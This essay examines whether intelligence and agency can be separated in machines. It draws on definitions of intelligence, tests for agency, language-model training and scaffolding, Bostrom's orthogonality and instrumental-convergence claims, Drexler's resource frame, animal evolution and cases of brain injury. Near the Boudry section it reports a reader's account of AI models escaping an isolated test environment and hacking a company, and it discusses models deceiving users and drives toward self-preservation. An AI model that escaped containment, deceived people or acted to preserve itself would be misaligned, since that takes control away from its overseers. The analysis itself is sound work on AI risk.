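# Are Intelligence and Agency Separable in Machines?

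## What do "intelligence" and "agency" mean for a machine, and what would it take for them to be separate?

Intelligence is the ability to model the world and to solve a wide range of problems. Agency is selecting and carrying out actions in the world because of their expected effect on a goal. In animals the two occur together, as when a rat learns the layout of a maze while looking for food.

A machine might have intelligence or agency without having both. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, works out the shapes of proteins and does nothing else with the answers. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps a floor clean day after day and can solve almost no other problem. People disagree about whether a machine could be very intelligent with little or no agency. On one view, agency is like lungs, which many intelligent animals have but which problem-solving does not require. On the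 opposing view, nothing becomes very intelligent without also becoming an agent.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the most serious dangers of advanced AI to agency, and proposes building systems that understand the world without pursuing goals in it. This proposal only makes sense if intelligence and agency are separable. Yet *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes the relationship between them as "not yet well understood". Part of the difficulty is that both words have several meanings, some of which make the two separable or inseparable by definition.

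### Two families of definitions of intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects dozens of definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists. Many are about problem solving or reasoning. Among psychologists, W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, and Lewis Terman defined it as the ability to think abstractly. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems. None of these three definitions mentions what the solver wants or whether it uses the solution.

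A system can do well on some tests of machine intelligence purely by predicting. In the C-Test, devised by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, the subject sees a sequence and supplies the missing item. After "a, d, g, j" comes "m". After the harder "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" comes "g", because two sequences alternate. Another proposed test replaces conversation with text compression. A program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, so the size of the compressed file measures how much the program has captured about language and the world. When Legg and Hutter wrote, the best compressors needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, and people needed about 1.

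The other family defines intelligence as success in reaching goals. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, called it the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Legg and Hutter took this side, and boiled the definitions they found most alike down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

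$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes the history so far, meaning all the agent's past observations, rewards and actions, and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, μ (mu), is a rule that takes the history and gives the probability of the next observation and reward. A reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is, and it represents the goal. V is the expected total reward for agent π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. E is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate.

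An environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The agent's "universal intelligence", Υ (upsilon), is the sum of its weighted results over all environments.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have a very low score. Its V for chess is high, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score. Nobody can compute Υ exactly either, because no program can calculate K for every case. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decision making across many environments but rejects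 the weighting's appeal to simplicity.

The symbol that matters most for the question of separation is π, the rule for choosing actions. A system that takes no actions has no π, so it has no V in any environment and therefore no intelligence score. This definition rules out intelligence without agency. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without any objective to apply its intelligence to, but wrote that its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

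This result is weaker than it looks, because the formula counts any symbol the system sends out as an "action". In one of Legg and Hutter's own examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and each guess is an action. By that standard, AlphaFold and a program that answers exam questions are both acting. Even doing nothing can earn a score if it is one of the options, and it is optimal in an environment that gives full reward whatever happens. The formula also sets no conditions on how the system works internally. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic look-up table of ready-made answers could earn a high score, and they do not consider this a problem.

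A look-up table, though, does not select its outputs because of their expected effects. So the formula ties intelligence to successful output, which is less than agency in the sense given at the start. A high score does require behaviour that resembles planning. In another of their environments, a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a little, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down on the next turn earns much more, so an agent that considers only the next reward will mostly stay at the bottom. But showing that intelligence needs real goal-directed choice would require a separate argument.

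### Agency, from thin to thick

Definitions of agency vary even more. Under one of the least demanding, from *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023), two electrons count as an agent. AI textbooks are not much stricter. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, so a thermostat counts as an agent. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders required an agent to interact with its environment, operate without direct outside control, and be able to adapt. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) adds goals to their list.

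Intelligence and agency are almost impossible to separate under a definition of agency as minimal as Russell and Norvig's, which requires only sensing and acting. A machine that receives a question and returns an answer does both, so every useful intelligent machine would be an agent, and the word "agent" would no longer single out the machines worth worrying about.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, avoid a cut-off. They treat agency as a profile across seven capacities, each of which a system may have to a greater or lesser extent:

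1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and putting resources such as energy or computation towards them.
3. Expectation: combining the first two to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of that value, or of some other criterion.
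5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when an outcome differs from what the system expected, and revising the expectation.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six without outside control.

A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of this, only a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva, or a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room, some title to being an agent. A grain of sand might trace the same path through the water as the larva, but nothing in the grain organises its movement around a task. Image classifiers and AlphaFold fall on the other side, since people do not usually call them agents: they predict and categorise, and take no other action.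 (Chai and Railton also hold that acting is how intelligence grows in the first place, which is a claim about causes and needs evidence of its own.)

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung proposes a shorter list of five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. A system with no goal-directedness has no agency at all. A pocket calculator has none, because it does not keep seeking out or maintaining any state. A chess engine has some, because its moves are easier to predict if one assumes it has aims such as capturing the queen. A language model with nothing attached to it lacks autonomy, since it runs only when prompted, and lacks efficacy, since it only produces text. Dung still credits it with a minimal goal, accurate text prediction. On this account, requiring a machine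 to have no agency is a very strict test, and it is more sensible to look for machines with little agency.

Bengio and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree, but their three factors are goal-directedness, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and intelligence. Because intelligence is one of the factors, their definition rules out agency without any intelligence but allows intelligence without agency. Their example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances and cannot act on the world. Dung considers this person still an agent, with high values on everything except efficacy. Dung's reading seems more useful for machines. A system that has plans and goals but no output connection could act on them once connected, so removing the connection is a poor example of separating intelligence from agency.

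### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

To find out whether a particular machine is an agent, an investigator needs a test as well as a list of capacities. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers one. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would charge a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow very well, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

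Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the mouse's chances of finding it swap. A mouse that knows about the change (from repeated trials, say) starts going left, and this switch is the evidence of agency.

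Further experiments show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is. This shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, with enough interventions of this kind and under some strong assumptions (including that agents always choose optimally), their algorithm correctly identifies which variables in a system are decisions and which are goals.

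The test is stricter than the textbook definition. A thermostat fails it, because the thermostat would carry on as before if its heater were rewired to cool the room. Its designers, however, would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat passes if the design process is counted as part of the system. Similarly, a network that learned by trial and error generally fails once its settings are frozen, while the process that trained it passes. Kenton and colleagues take this to show that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. It also means that the same trained network can count as an agent or not, depending on what the investigator includes in the system.

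*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a related objection. The method needs a special kind of variable to represent how each part of the system works, but essentially the same causal model can be written with or without these variables. The algorithm finds an agent in only one of the two versions.

Abel and colleagues think that the problem is general. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer. The goal condition is the most troublesome, because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock rolling down a hillside fits the goal of rolling down. Excluding such goals as meaningless requires a criterion that behaviour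 alone does not provide.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) replies that agency would then be a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system, and looks instead for a difference in how agents process information. This objection identifies a cost of the view more than a mistake in it. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof. Either way, the claim that a machine has no agency is incomplete until someone says what the machine includes, which could be the trained network alone, the network with the software around it, or the whole arrangement with its training process.

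### Goals of one's own

Philosophers have often required more of an agent than adaptive pursuit of a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe one tradition in which an agent must act on beliefs and desires, and another that distinguishes simple agency from the kind that includes reflection. A dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can also wonder why they eat under stress and resolve to stop. Dung's fifth dimension also concerns reflection, since it requires the ability to recognise one's reasons as reasons and to endorse or reject them.

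Some definitions also require that an agent's goals be its own, meaning that the system originates or sustains them itself instead of receiving them from a designer or user. Computer scientists disagree about this. Of the seven definitions in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, one from 1997 describes an agent as pursuing "its own agenda", while one from 1999 describes it as meeting its design objectives. Bruiger's independent essay *The Value Alignment Problem* (2021) goes furthest, reserving true agency for systems that maintain themselves as organisms do. Chai and Railton observe that the goals of present AI systems mostly come from outside, as when a passenger gives a driverless car its destination. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that AI researchers generally use much looser conditions for agency than those applied to humans.

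It is better to define "agency" as goal-directed action and to treat having goals of one's own as an additional property, which a given agent may or may not have. A machine that books flights, moves money or rewrites software in pursuit of a goal that somebody typed in is acting on the world, whoever owns the goal. If agency required goals of one's own, it would be easy to separate from intelligence. A chess engine, which plays superbly but has no goals of its own, would already be a narrow example of competence without agency, but that would not reassure anyone who worries about what AI agents do.

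### How a language model is made, and where action enters

Most of the argument today concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, the network processes a huge collection of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the next word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make the one that actually came next more probable. The network's outputs do not affect the text, which is already written. The immediate result is a predictor, a system that gives probabilities or answers without choosing them for their effect on the world.

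In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system acts and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts it to score higher in future. The score may depend on whether the system wins a game, whether a program it writes passes its tests, or how people rate a chatbot's replies. This training strengthens outputs because of their consequences, which is much closer to the definition of agency.

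A scaffold is ordinary software that repeatedly feeds a model observations and carries out the actions the model names. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the new AI agents as models with scaffolding for reasoning, memory and tool use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a loop can turn even their own proposed non-agentic system into part of an agent, if a user asks it what to do to achieve some goal and keeps feeding in what happened after each action. The network itself need not change, so whether the model is an agent is a separate question from whether the product is one.

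### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that intelligence and agency are "independent" or "separate" may mean quite different things by it.

The claim that intelligence and agency are separable may mean only that they are different concepts. Dung notes that bacteria are minimal agents without being intelligent, so the two words cannot mean the same thing. But a difference in meaning proves little about whether a machine can have one without the other. "Has a heart" and "has kidneys" also differ in meaning, yet an animal that has one usually has the other.

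A bolder claim is that the properties are separable in principle, meaning someone could build a system with a high degree of one and little of the other, whether or not anyone does. This is already settled in one direction, since the sponge larva and the vacuum cleaner have modest agency and very little intelligence. The dispute is over whether a machine could be highly intelligent with little agency. One clear example would prove the claim. To refute it, someone would have to show that no such machine could exist, or that building one always produces an agent along the way.

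The strongest claim of separability, that intelligence and agency are uncorrelated in practice, is probably false. Dung, who maintains that the two are distinct, still expects the capacity for long-term planning to correlate strongly with general intelligence in both animals and AI systems. Any measured correlation would also depend on the population chosen. Including rocks, which have neither property, would raise it, and a count of individual animals would mostly describe insects. The relevant population here is the machines that people build or could readily build, and the methods that make a network better at many difficult tasks may well make it better at pursuing goals too.

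Intelligence and agency could be separable in principle even if they are strongly correlated in practice. People who argue about separability tend to miss this. If one person says that an intelligent machine need not be an agent, and another answers that everyone is turning intelligent machines into agents, both can be right.

### Why this is not the orthogonality thesis

The well-known orthogonality thesis is about which goal an agent has, so it doesn't answer whether intelligence can exist without agency. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposed that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so that in principle a clever agent and a dim one could share nearly any goal. A superintelligent machine might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom pictures a graph with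 intelligence on one axis and goals on the other. Each point on it is a possible agent with some goal, so the graph doesn't include systems with no goals.

The two questions can therefore have different answers. Someone might accept that a brilliant agent could care only about paperclips and still think that anything brilliant must be an agent of some kind. Someone else might reject Bostrom's thesis, because they think great intelligence would lead any agent to see what is morally right, yet believe that a brilliant machine could have no goals. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This leaves room for a machine without goals, since a system could in principle apply that skill to other people's ends when asked.

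Bostrom's companion claim, instrumental convergence, has the same restriction. It holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in existence and keeping their goals unchanged. An agent that still exists tomorrow, for example, can do more to achieve its goal. This argument doesn't apply to a system without goals, so it matters a great deal whether such a system could also be highly intelligent. Bruiger notes that Bostrom later raised this as a separate question.

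## What does the link between intelligence and agency in animals tell us about machines?

Every known animal that is good at solving problems also pursues goals. Chimpanzees, crows, elephants and dolphins, for example, look for food, avoid danger and compete for mates. Many people therefore expect a very intelligent machine to pursue goals as well. Eric Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026) calls this the "creature frame", the idea, taken from animals and people, that an intelligent system will have its own goals, try to preserve itself and resist constraints. Whether this expectation is reasonable depends on why intelligence and agency go together in animals.

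### The lungs argument

A comparison with lungs shows what is wrong with reasoning straight from animals to machines.

1. Many of the most intelligent animals, including apes, crows, elephants and dolphins, have lungs.
2. They have lungs because they inherited them from a common ancestor and because their bodies need oxygen.
3. A machine has no such ancestor and no need for oxygen, so nobody concludes from these animals that an intelligent machine needs lungs.
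4. The same animals also have agency. That correlation alone does not show that an intelligent machine needs agency.

The correlation between intelligence and agency in animals carries over to machines only if its cause is also present in them. This removes one reason to think that intelligence requires agency, but there may be others.

Some of the causes that shape animals also shape machines. Sharks and dolphins have very similar bodies, although dolphins descend from four-legged land animals. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar's *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the resemblance to the laws of hydrodynamics, which favour one rough shape for anything that has to move through water quickly and efficiently. A torpedo has neither gills nor lungs, but it is streamlined because the same laws apply to it. Kulveit and Hadshar think that some pressures on the evolution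 of minds may be equally general and apply to AI. Agency could therefore be like lungs, which animals need for reasons that don't apply to machines, or like a streamlined shape, which the same pressures produce in both.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares intelligence with physical strength in *GPT as an intelligence forklift*. Barak is much weaker than Olga Liashchuk, who can carry a 300-kilogram yoke, but he is stronger than her when he drives a forklift. The forklift provides the strength and the driver decides what to lift, so strength can belong to a whole system instead of an individual. In animals, strength always belongs to a creature that uses it for its own purposes, but engineers long ago built machines that have strength but no purposes of their own. The comparison makes a similar separation for intelligence easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that the separation is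 possible. A forklift makes no decisions when it lifts a crate, while solving a hard problem may involve many decisions about what to try next.

People make the same kind of argument about consciousness. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* points out that intelligence and consciousness may go together in humans without going together in general. But it distinguishes the two partly by describing intelligence as mainly about doing things, such as assembling furniture, which ties intelligence more closely to agency. It's easy to point out that a correlation might be an accident of biology, but showing that it is one requires an account of the biology.

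### What natural selection kept, and what training keeps

The usual account starts from natural selection. Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that being smart is different from wanting something, and that humans do both because their intelligence came from a competitive process. In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that machines never had to evolve and so never acquired a survival instinct. They argued that intelligence by itself does not create a drive to dominate.

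Drexler explains the link through natural selection, which acts on whole organisms. A brain uses a lot of energy, and an animal that understood its surroundings perfectly but never acted on that understanding would starve. Evolution therefore kept cognitive abilities only where they supported behaviour that served survival and reproduction, or where they were by-products of genes that did. Self-preservation comes first, because an organism that fails to maintain itself passes nothing on.

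In machine learning, developers and their algorithms select other things. They keep parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, architectures that learn efficiently, and datasets that lead to the behaviour they want. Nothing in this process rewards a system for continuing to exist. Even the route to a good result is different: an organism that dies young contributes nothing further, while a half-trained network that performs badly still provides the information for its next adjustment. Drexler lists five traits that organisms need and that AI systems could do without:

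| Trait | Why organisms need it | Why an AI system could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Species persist through it | People can build and copy the system |
| Self-modification | Growth, healing and learning depend on it | Developers can update the system from outside |
| Continuity | Death ends an organism's contribution to evolution | Users can start a copy whenever they need one |
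| Acting on the world | An organism must act to survive | The system can persist without acting, and can respond without initiating |
| Goal-directedness | Every capacity serves fitness | Goal-directed behaviour is a range of learned patterns, which need not organise the whole system |

The argument is convincing about survival instincts but less so about agency, which is a broader category. A program that books flights on request is an agent, though it has no interest in its own future. Drexler says current systems have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their intelligence to a task when someone prompts them or gives them a role. Pinker, Zador and LeCun were also mainly answering fears that machines would want to take over. Even if they are right about domination, a highly intelligent machine might still have to be an agent of a more obedient kind.

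Selecting for performance on a task can also select for agency if the task requires acting in the world. Training that rewards success in running a laboratory, for example, will favour systems that choose actions for their consequences, whereas labelling photographs requires no such actions. Drexler compares AI development with the breeding of domestic animals, since in both cases people keep what is useful or pleasing to them. Breeding made cattle docile and dogs dependent on their owners, but the animals remained agents. A sheepdog would be useless if it didn't pursue the goal of gathering the sheep. However, breeders had only agents to start from, while AI developers can start from systems that aren't agents.

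A further difficulty is that language models inherit something from evolution through their training text. People wrote that text, and people value staying alive, seek power and work towards distant aims. Drexler accepts that models learn these patterns and can reproduce them when the context calls for them. Agency differs from lungs here, because a machine can't get lungs by reading about breathing, but it might get some of what it needs to carry out a plan by learning to continue stories about people with plans. Drexler thinks these learned patterns are easier to change than the drives around which evolution built whole organisms. That may be right, but *The Resource Frame* gives no measurements to support it.

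The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), builds on Drexler's essay and thinks the word "goal" misleads people because it covers two different things. Evolved creatures have lasting drives that hold across situations and come with a deep impulse towards self-preservation, while digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. Boudry uses deception as an example. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't know it is deceiving predators, but its genes benefit because they leave more copies when the deception works. According to Boudry, a language model that misleads a user doesn't benefit in this way once it is in use, since its future doesn't depend on whether the user believed it.

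Boudry may draw this distinction too sharply. Companies retire models that customers dislike and train new ones partly on how the old ones did, so what works for a model now can shape its successors. Boudry does allow that AI systems replicating in the wild could evolve drives of their own after enough generations. Readers of the essay raised a more immediate objection. One cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader argued that a system without malice or ego can still act against people if it is very good at pursuing its task. Boudry's distinction doesn't answer this objection, because the harm came from competent pursuit of a goal, whatever kind of goal it was.

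Drexler also argues that anyone who says sufficient intelligence always brings dangerous autonomous agency is making a claim about every possible system, so Drexler only has to show that some capable systems can avoid it. Drexler is right about separability in principle, but the difference between evolution and training is only a reason to expect an example of such a system. Drexler also cites Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence for the claim that intelligence and goals are orthogonal. This doesn't support separability, because the orthogonality thesis is only about which goal an agent has.

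### Does any animal break the link?

Octopuses are an exception to the correlation between intelligence and lungs. They open jars, learn mazes and escape from aquarium tanks, but they breathe through gills. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and had no lungs. One branch of its descendants produced intelligent animals with lungs, and another produced intelligent animals without them.

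Biologists need cases like this because counting species can be misleading. Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of hooves. Many animals have them, but those animals share a common ancestor, so the number of hoofed species is only weak evidence that hooves are the best solution. The evidence would be much stronger if unrelated lineages had each evolved hooves separately, as lineages did with organs for seeing, possibly hundreds of times. Apes, crows, elephants and dolphins all inherited lungs from a common ancestor, so they are closer to one observation than to four about whether intelligence needs lungs.

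Higher intelligence evolved several times, in primates, crows and their relatives, whales and dolphins, and elephants, but always in animals that already had agency. These cases are therefore weaker evidence that intelligence depends on agency than they would be if agency had appeared anew each time. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* describes the autonomous pursuit of goals as the defining feature of animal behaviour, present since the dawn of animal life. Even *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, steers by the chemicals around it, while fruit flies court mates and mice raid pantries.

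Every lineage that became intelligent, including the octopus's, already had agency. No lineage without agency has ever come under pressure to become intelligent, so we have never seen whether one could. As far as anyone knows, intelligence and agency are perfectly correlated in animals, but this is poor evidence that intelligence requires agency. We would see the same correlation if animals simply had agency first and never had any reason to lose it.

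The correlation is also weaker than "perfect" suggests, since agency comes in degrees. Kulveit and Hadshar call agency only "somewhat convergent". They define it as how well one can predict what a creature will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For most animals this works only moderately well, and a good prediction also requires a lot of information about the animal's instincts and habits. They tentatively suggest that this is because pursuing goals coherently takes more information processing, which often outweighs the benefit. If they are right, greater intelligence would make stronger agency easier to achieve but not inevitable, and a machine with plenty of cheap computing power would be under less pressure to stay incoherent.

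Like the sponge larva, some other organisms are agents with very little intelligence. An amoeba has no brain, but it can still find food. According to the blog The Deep Dish, its internal chemistry keeps a trace of the chemical signals it met earlier, and it heads towards nutrients by comparing these with present conditions. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) similarly argues that the behaviour of bacteria and the Venus flytrap depends on a lasting internal state and serves biological objectives.

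Ants are harder to classify than the amoeba. Colonies go to war, keep other insects as livestock, move nests together and choose the best of several nest sites. In the discussion below Barak's essay, one reader took this as evidence that high agency can coexist with little intelligence, since research on social insects attributes such feats to coordination among individuals more than to clever individuals. Another replied that ants are both quite intelligent and quite agentic. The two may have been talking about different things. A single ant has modest amounts of both. The colony behaves much more like a planner than any of its members, but if the colony is the agent, then its problem solving should count as the intelligence, and choosing the best of several nests is respectable problem solving.

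Barak suggests that as humans became more intelligent, they became better able to choose their own goals instead of following ones laid down in advance. However, a reader who compared research on monkeys with research on people noticed that trained monkeys often refuse to do the task, even when water is restricted and they would earn a drink. Human volunteers listen to half an hour of instructions, hear that they can leave at any time and keep the money, and then work hard because somebody asked them to. This is an anecdote, but it illustrates that high intelligence in people includes an unusual ability to take on other people's goals, so even in our own species, being intelligent is not the same as pursuing one's own goals.

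Animals had agency for hundreds of millions of years before any of them could play chess, whereas computers could play chess long before robots could tidy a kitchen. The Transmitter's article recalls the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation, almost 40 years ago, that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, while the perception and mobility of a one-year-old remained difficult or impossible. This difference in order is better evidence for separability than anything in zoology, but it concerns narrow skills, and people disagree about whether it extends to broad intelligence.

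### Patients who can think but do not begin

Brain injuries can separate abilities that go together in healthy people. Drexler gives an example in *Why intelligence isn't a thing*. An adult with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories, may keep great expertise while learning nothing new. Another kind of injury comes close to separating intelligence from agency.

Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, described three patients who became dramatically inactive after poisoning damaged their brains. They had little or no difficulty moving, their intellectual capacities were normal, and the inactivity went away when someone stimulated them. Brain scans showed damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, mainly in a part called the globus pallidus. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain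 that help select and start actions. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, gave the condition its now common name and added that patients typically say their minds are empty when nothing is stimulating them. One of the patients, a businessman who fell ill after a wasp sting, could still play bridge at a high level once someone got him started. Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois later classified the deficit as the most severe of three forms of apathy.

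Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes in more detail how such patients behave when left alone. A retired police officer of 64 made no plans and never asked for food, even after going more than 24 hours without it. He ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. A 60-year-old professor, who had once started work at three in the morning, would sit silently in front of his neurologist until he was asked a question, then answer appropriately but briefly. When asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always said that he had been thinking of nothing. He remained like this for more than seven years. In both men, tiny strokes had damaged the head of the caudate nucleus, another part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain.

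Habib also retells a case from a group in Marseille led by Ali-Chérif. A 19-year-old woman with carbon monoxide poisoning sat down on a bench in her village square one morning for a short rest. Her parents found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she got badly sunburnt because she didn't move when the shade of her umbrella shifted.

These patients' intelligence seems largely intact. The professor had normal memory and high intellectual functioning, and the police officer scored within normal limits on most tests. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported eight more patients with inertia, loss of drive and preserved intellect. They also found reduced activity in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain that is important for planning, in the seven patients they scanned for it. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a review of research on brain injury,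 describes patients who can explain in detail what needs doing but never begin. One man shaved and changed his clothes only when his wife told him to.

These patients may have a quite specific fault. *Disconnecting force from money* proposes that it lies in incentive motivation, the process that turns an expected reward into activity. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient who was profoundly apathetic and insensitive to reward. A drug treatment acting on dopamine reversed the insensitivity. Agency means choosing actions for their expected effect on a goal, so the damage seems to affect a fairly central part of agency.

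One patient's recovery provides more evidence that drive and problem solving rely on different circuits. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) follows a 26-year-old kitchen aide for three years after a heroin overdose stopped his heart. At first he neither spoke nor started anything unless prompted. Between 15 and 36 months after the injury, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent, and he began choosing films and going shopping, but his cognitive test results hardly changed. He scored 99 at 15 months and 92 at 36 months on Raven's matrices, a test of non-verbal reasoning with an average score of 100. After a delay, he recalled five words from a list at the first test and three at the second, when about 14 is normal.

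This man scored about average on one reasoning test while he still lacked most of his drive, and his drive came back but his memory did not. Riveros and colleagues also cite one patient who lost drive but kept planning and mental flexibility, and another who lost those abilities but kept drive. They caution that this evidence is limited, because such cases are very rare and lack of oxygen had widespread effects on their own patient's brain.

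The cases help the lungs argument up to a point. They show that a human brain can keep a good deal of intelligence after losing most of its self-started activity. These patients lack initiative, but they still have some agency. A man playing bridge chooses cards in order to win, even if somebody had to sit him down at the table. All of the patients also built up their intelligence over decades of ordinary active life, so the cases can't show whether someone who had never acted could have become intelligent.

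Some details even support a link. The professor lost his inner activity along with his outer activity. Apparently thinking also has to be started and kept going, and damage that stops a person from getting up for lunch can stop them from wondering about anything. A normal score shows what a patient can do when an examiner's questions supply the missing initiative. It doesn't show what the patient would work out alone, which in the professor's case was apparently nothing.

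The professor's one serious failure fits this explanation. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the subject sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which. The examiner says only whether each choice is right, so the subject must find the rule by trial and error. After 50 attempts the professor had not found the first rule. Finding a rule this way is a small piece of research, and one would expect a lack of initiative to make it harder. But the patient whom Riveros and colleagues cite had lost drive without having this deficit, so the professor's strokes may instead have damaged two neighbouring circuits. With so few patients it is hard to tell.

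Prompting also has limits. Ali-Chérif's group found that their patients' actions tended to stop unless somebody kept encouraging them, and Habib notes that in some cases encouragement doesn't work at all. When it does work, a persistent relative can help the patient get through a day that the patient could not manage alone. A language model that needs a prompt to act is loosely similar, and a scaffold can supply the prompts as the relative does. A model's lack of initiative therefore does little to guarantee that it will stay inactive, because initiative is easy to supply from outside.

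### An organ or a function?

The most serious objection to the lungs argument is that agency might be like the supply of oxygen rather than like lungs, which are only one way of getting it. Octopuses use gills and insects use a network of air tubes, but every large animal brain needs oxygen from somewhere. Someone who had studied only mammals and birds would be right to suspect that an animal's intelligence needs oxygen, even though it doesn't need lungs. If agency is like the oxygen supply, an intelligent machine could lack everything that makes animals agents, such as hunger, fear and a body to look after, but it would still need something that did the same job.

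Whether machines need what intelligent animals need depends on how broadly we describe the function. All intelligent animals need oxygen, but no computer does, and no machine needs lungs. But if the function of breathing is to help provide energy, then every computer needs that too, and gets it through a cable. We can't tell from animals alone how broadly to describe agency. Hunting for food seems to be like lungs, a particular solution to a problem that machines don't have. Gathering information by testing the world, or deciding which line of thought to follow next, could be much more general.

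Agency may contribute to intelligence in at least two ways. The first is through learning, and Chai and Railton emphasise that action is a primary way to learn. The second is by directing thought, an ability the professor lost along with his appetite. A long proof or a scientific investigation involves thousands of decisions about what to try, and it isn't obvious that anything could make them well without choosing them for their expected effect on a goal. If nothing could, a machine able to do original research would have to make some goal-directed choices, though these might all concern its own calculations and aim only at solving the problem someone had set it.

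Defenders of separability still have a good answer to this objection. A function can be necessary even if the machine doesn't perform it. A patient on heart-lung bypass still needs oxygen, but equipment outside the body provides it. Similarly, language models learn from text written by people who acted in the world, and users decide which questions to ask. Agency would then be essential to the system of people and model together, but could be mostly absent from the model itself. Animals can't show whether this works, because every animal has had to supply its own agency.

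## Can a system know a great deal and choose nothing?

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of whether knowledge and choice are separable than the study of animals, which can't settle the question. Researchers have written one formula for an ideal predictor and another for an ideal agent, and the agent's formula contains the predictor's. We can therefore delete the part that selects actions and see exactly what remains.

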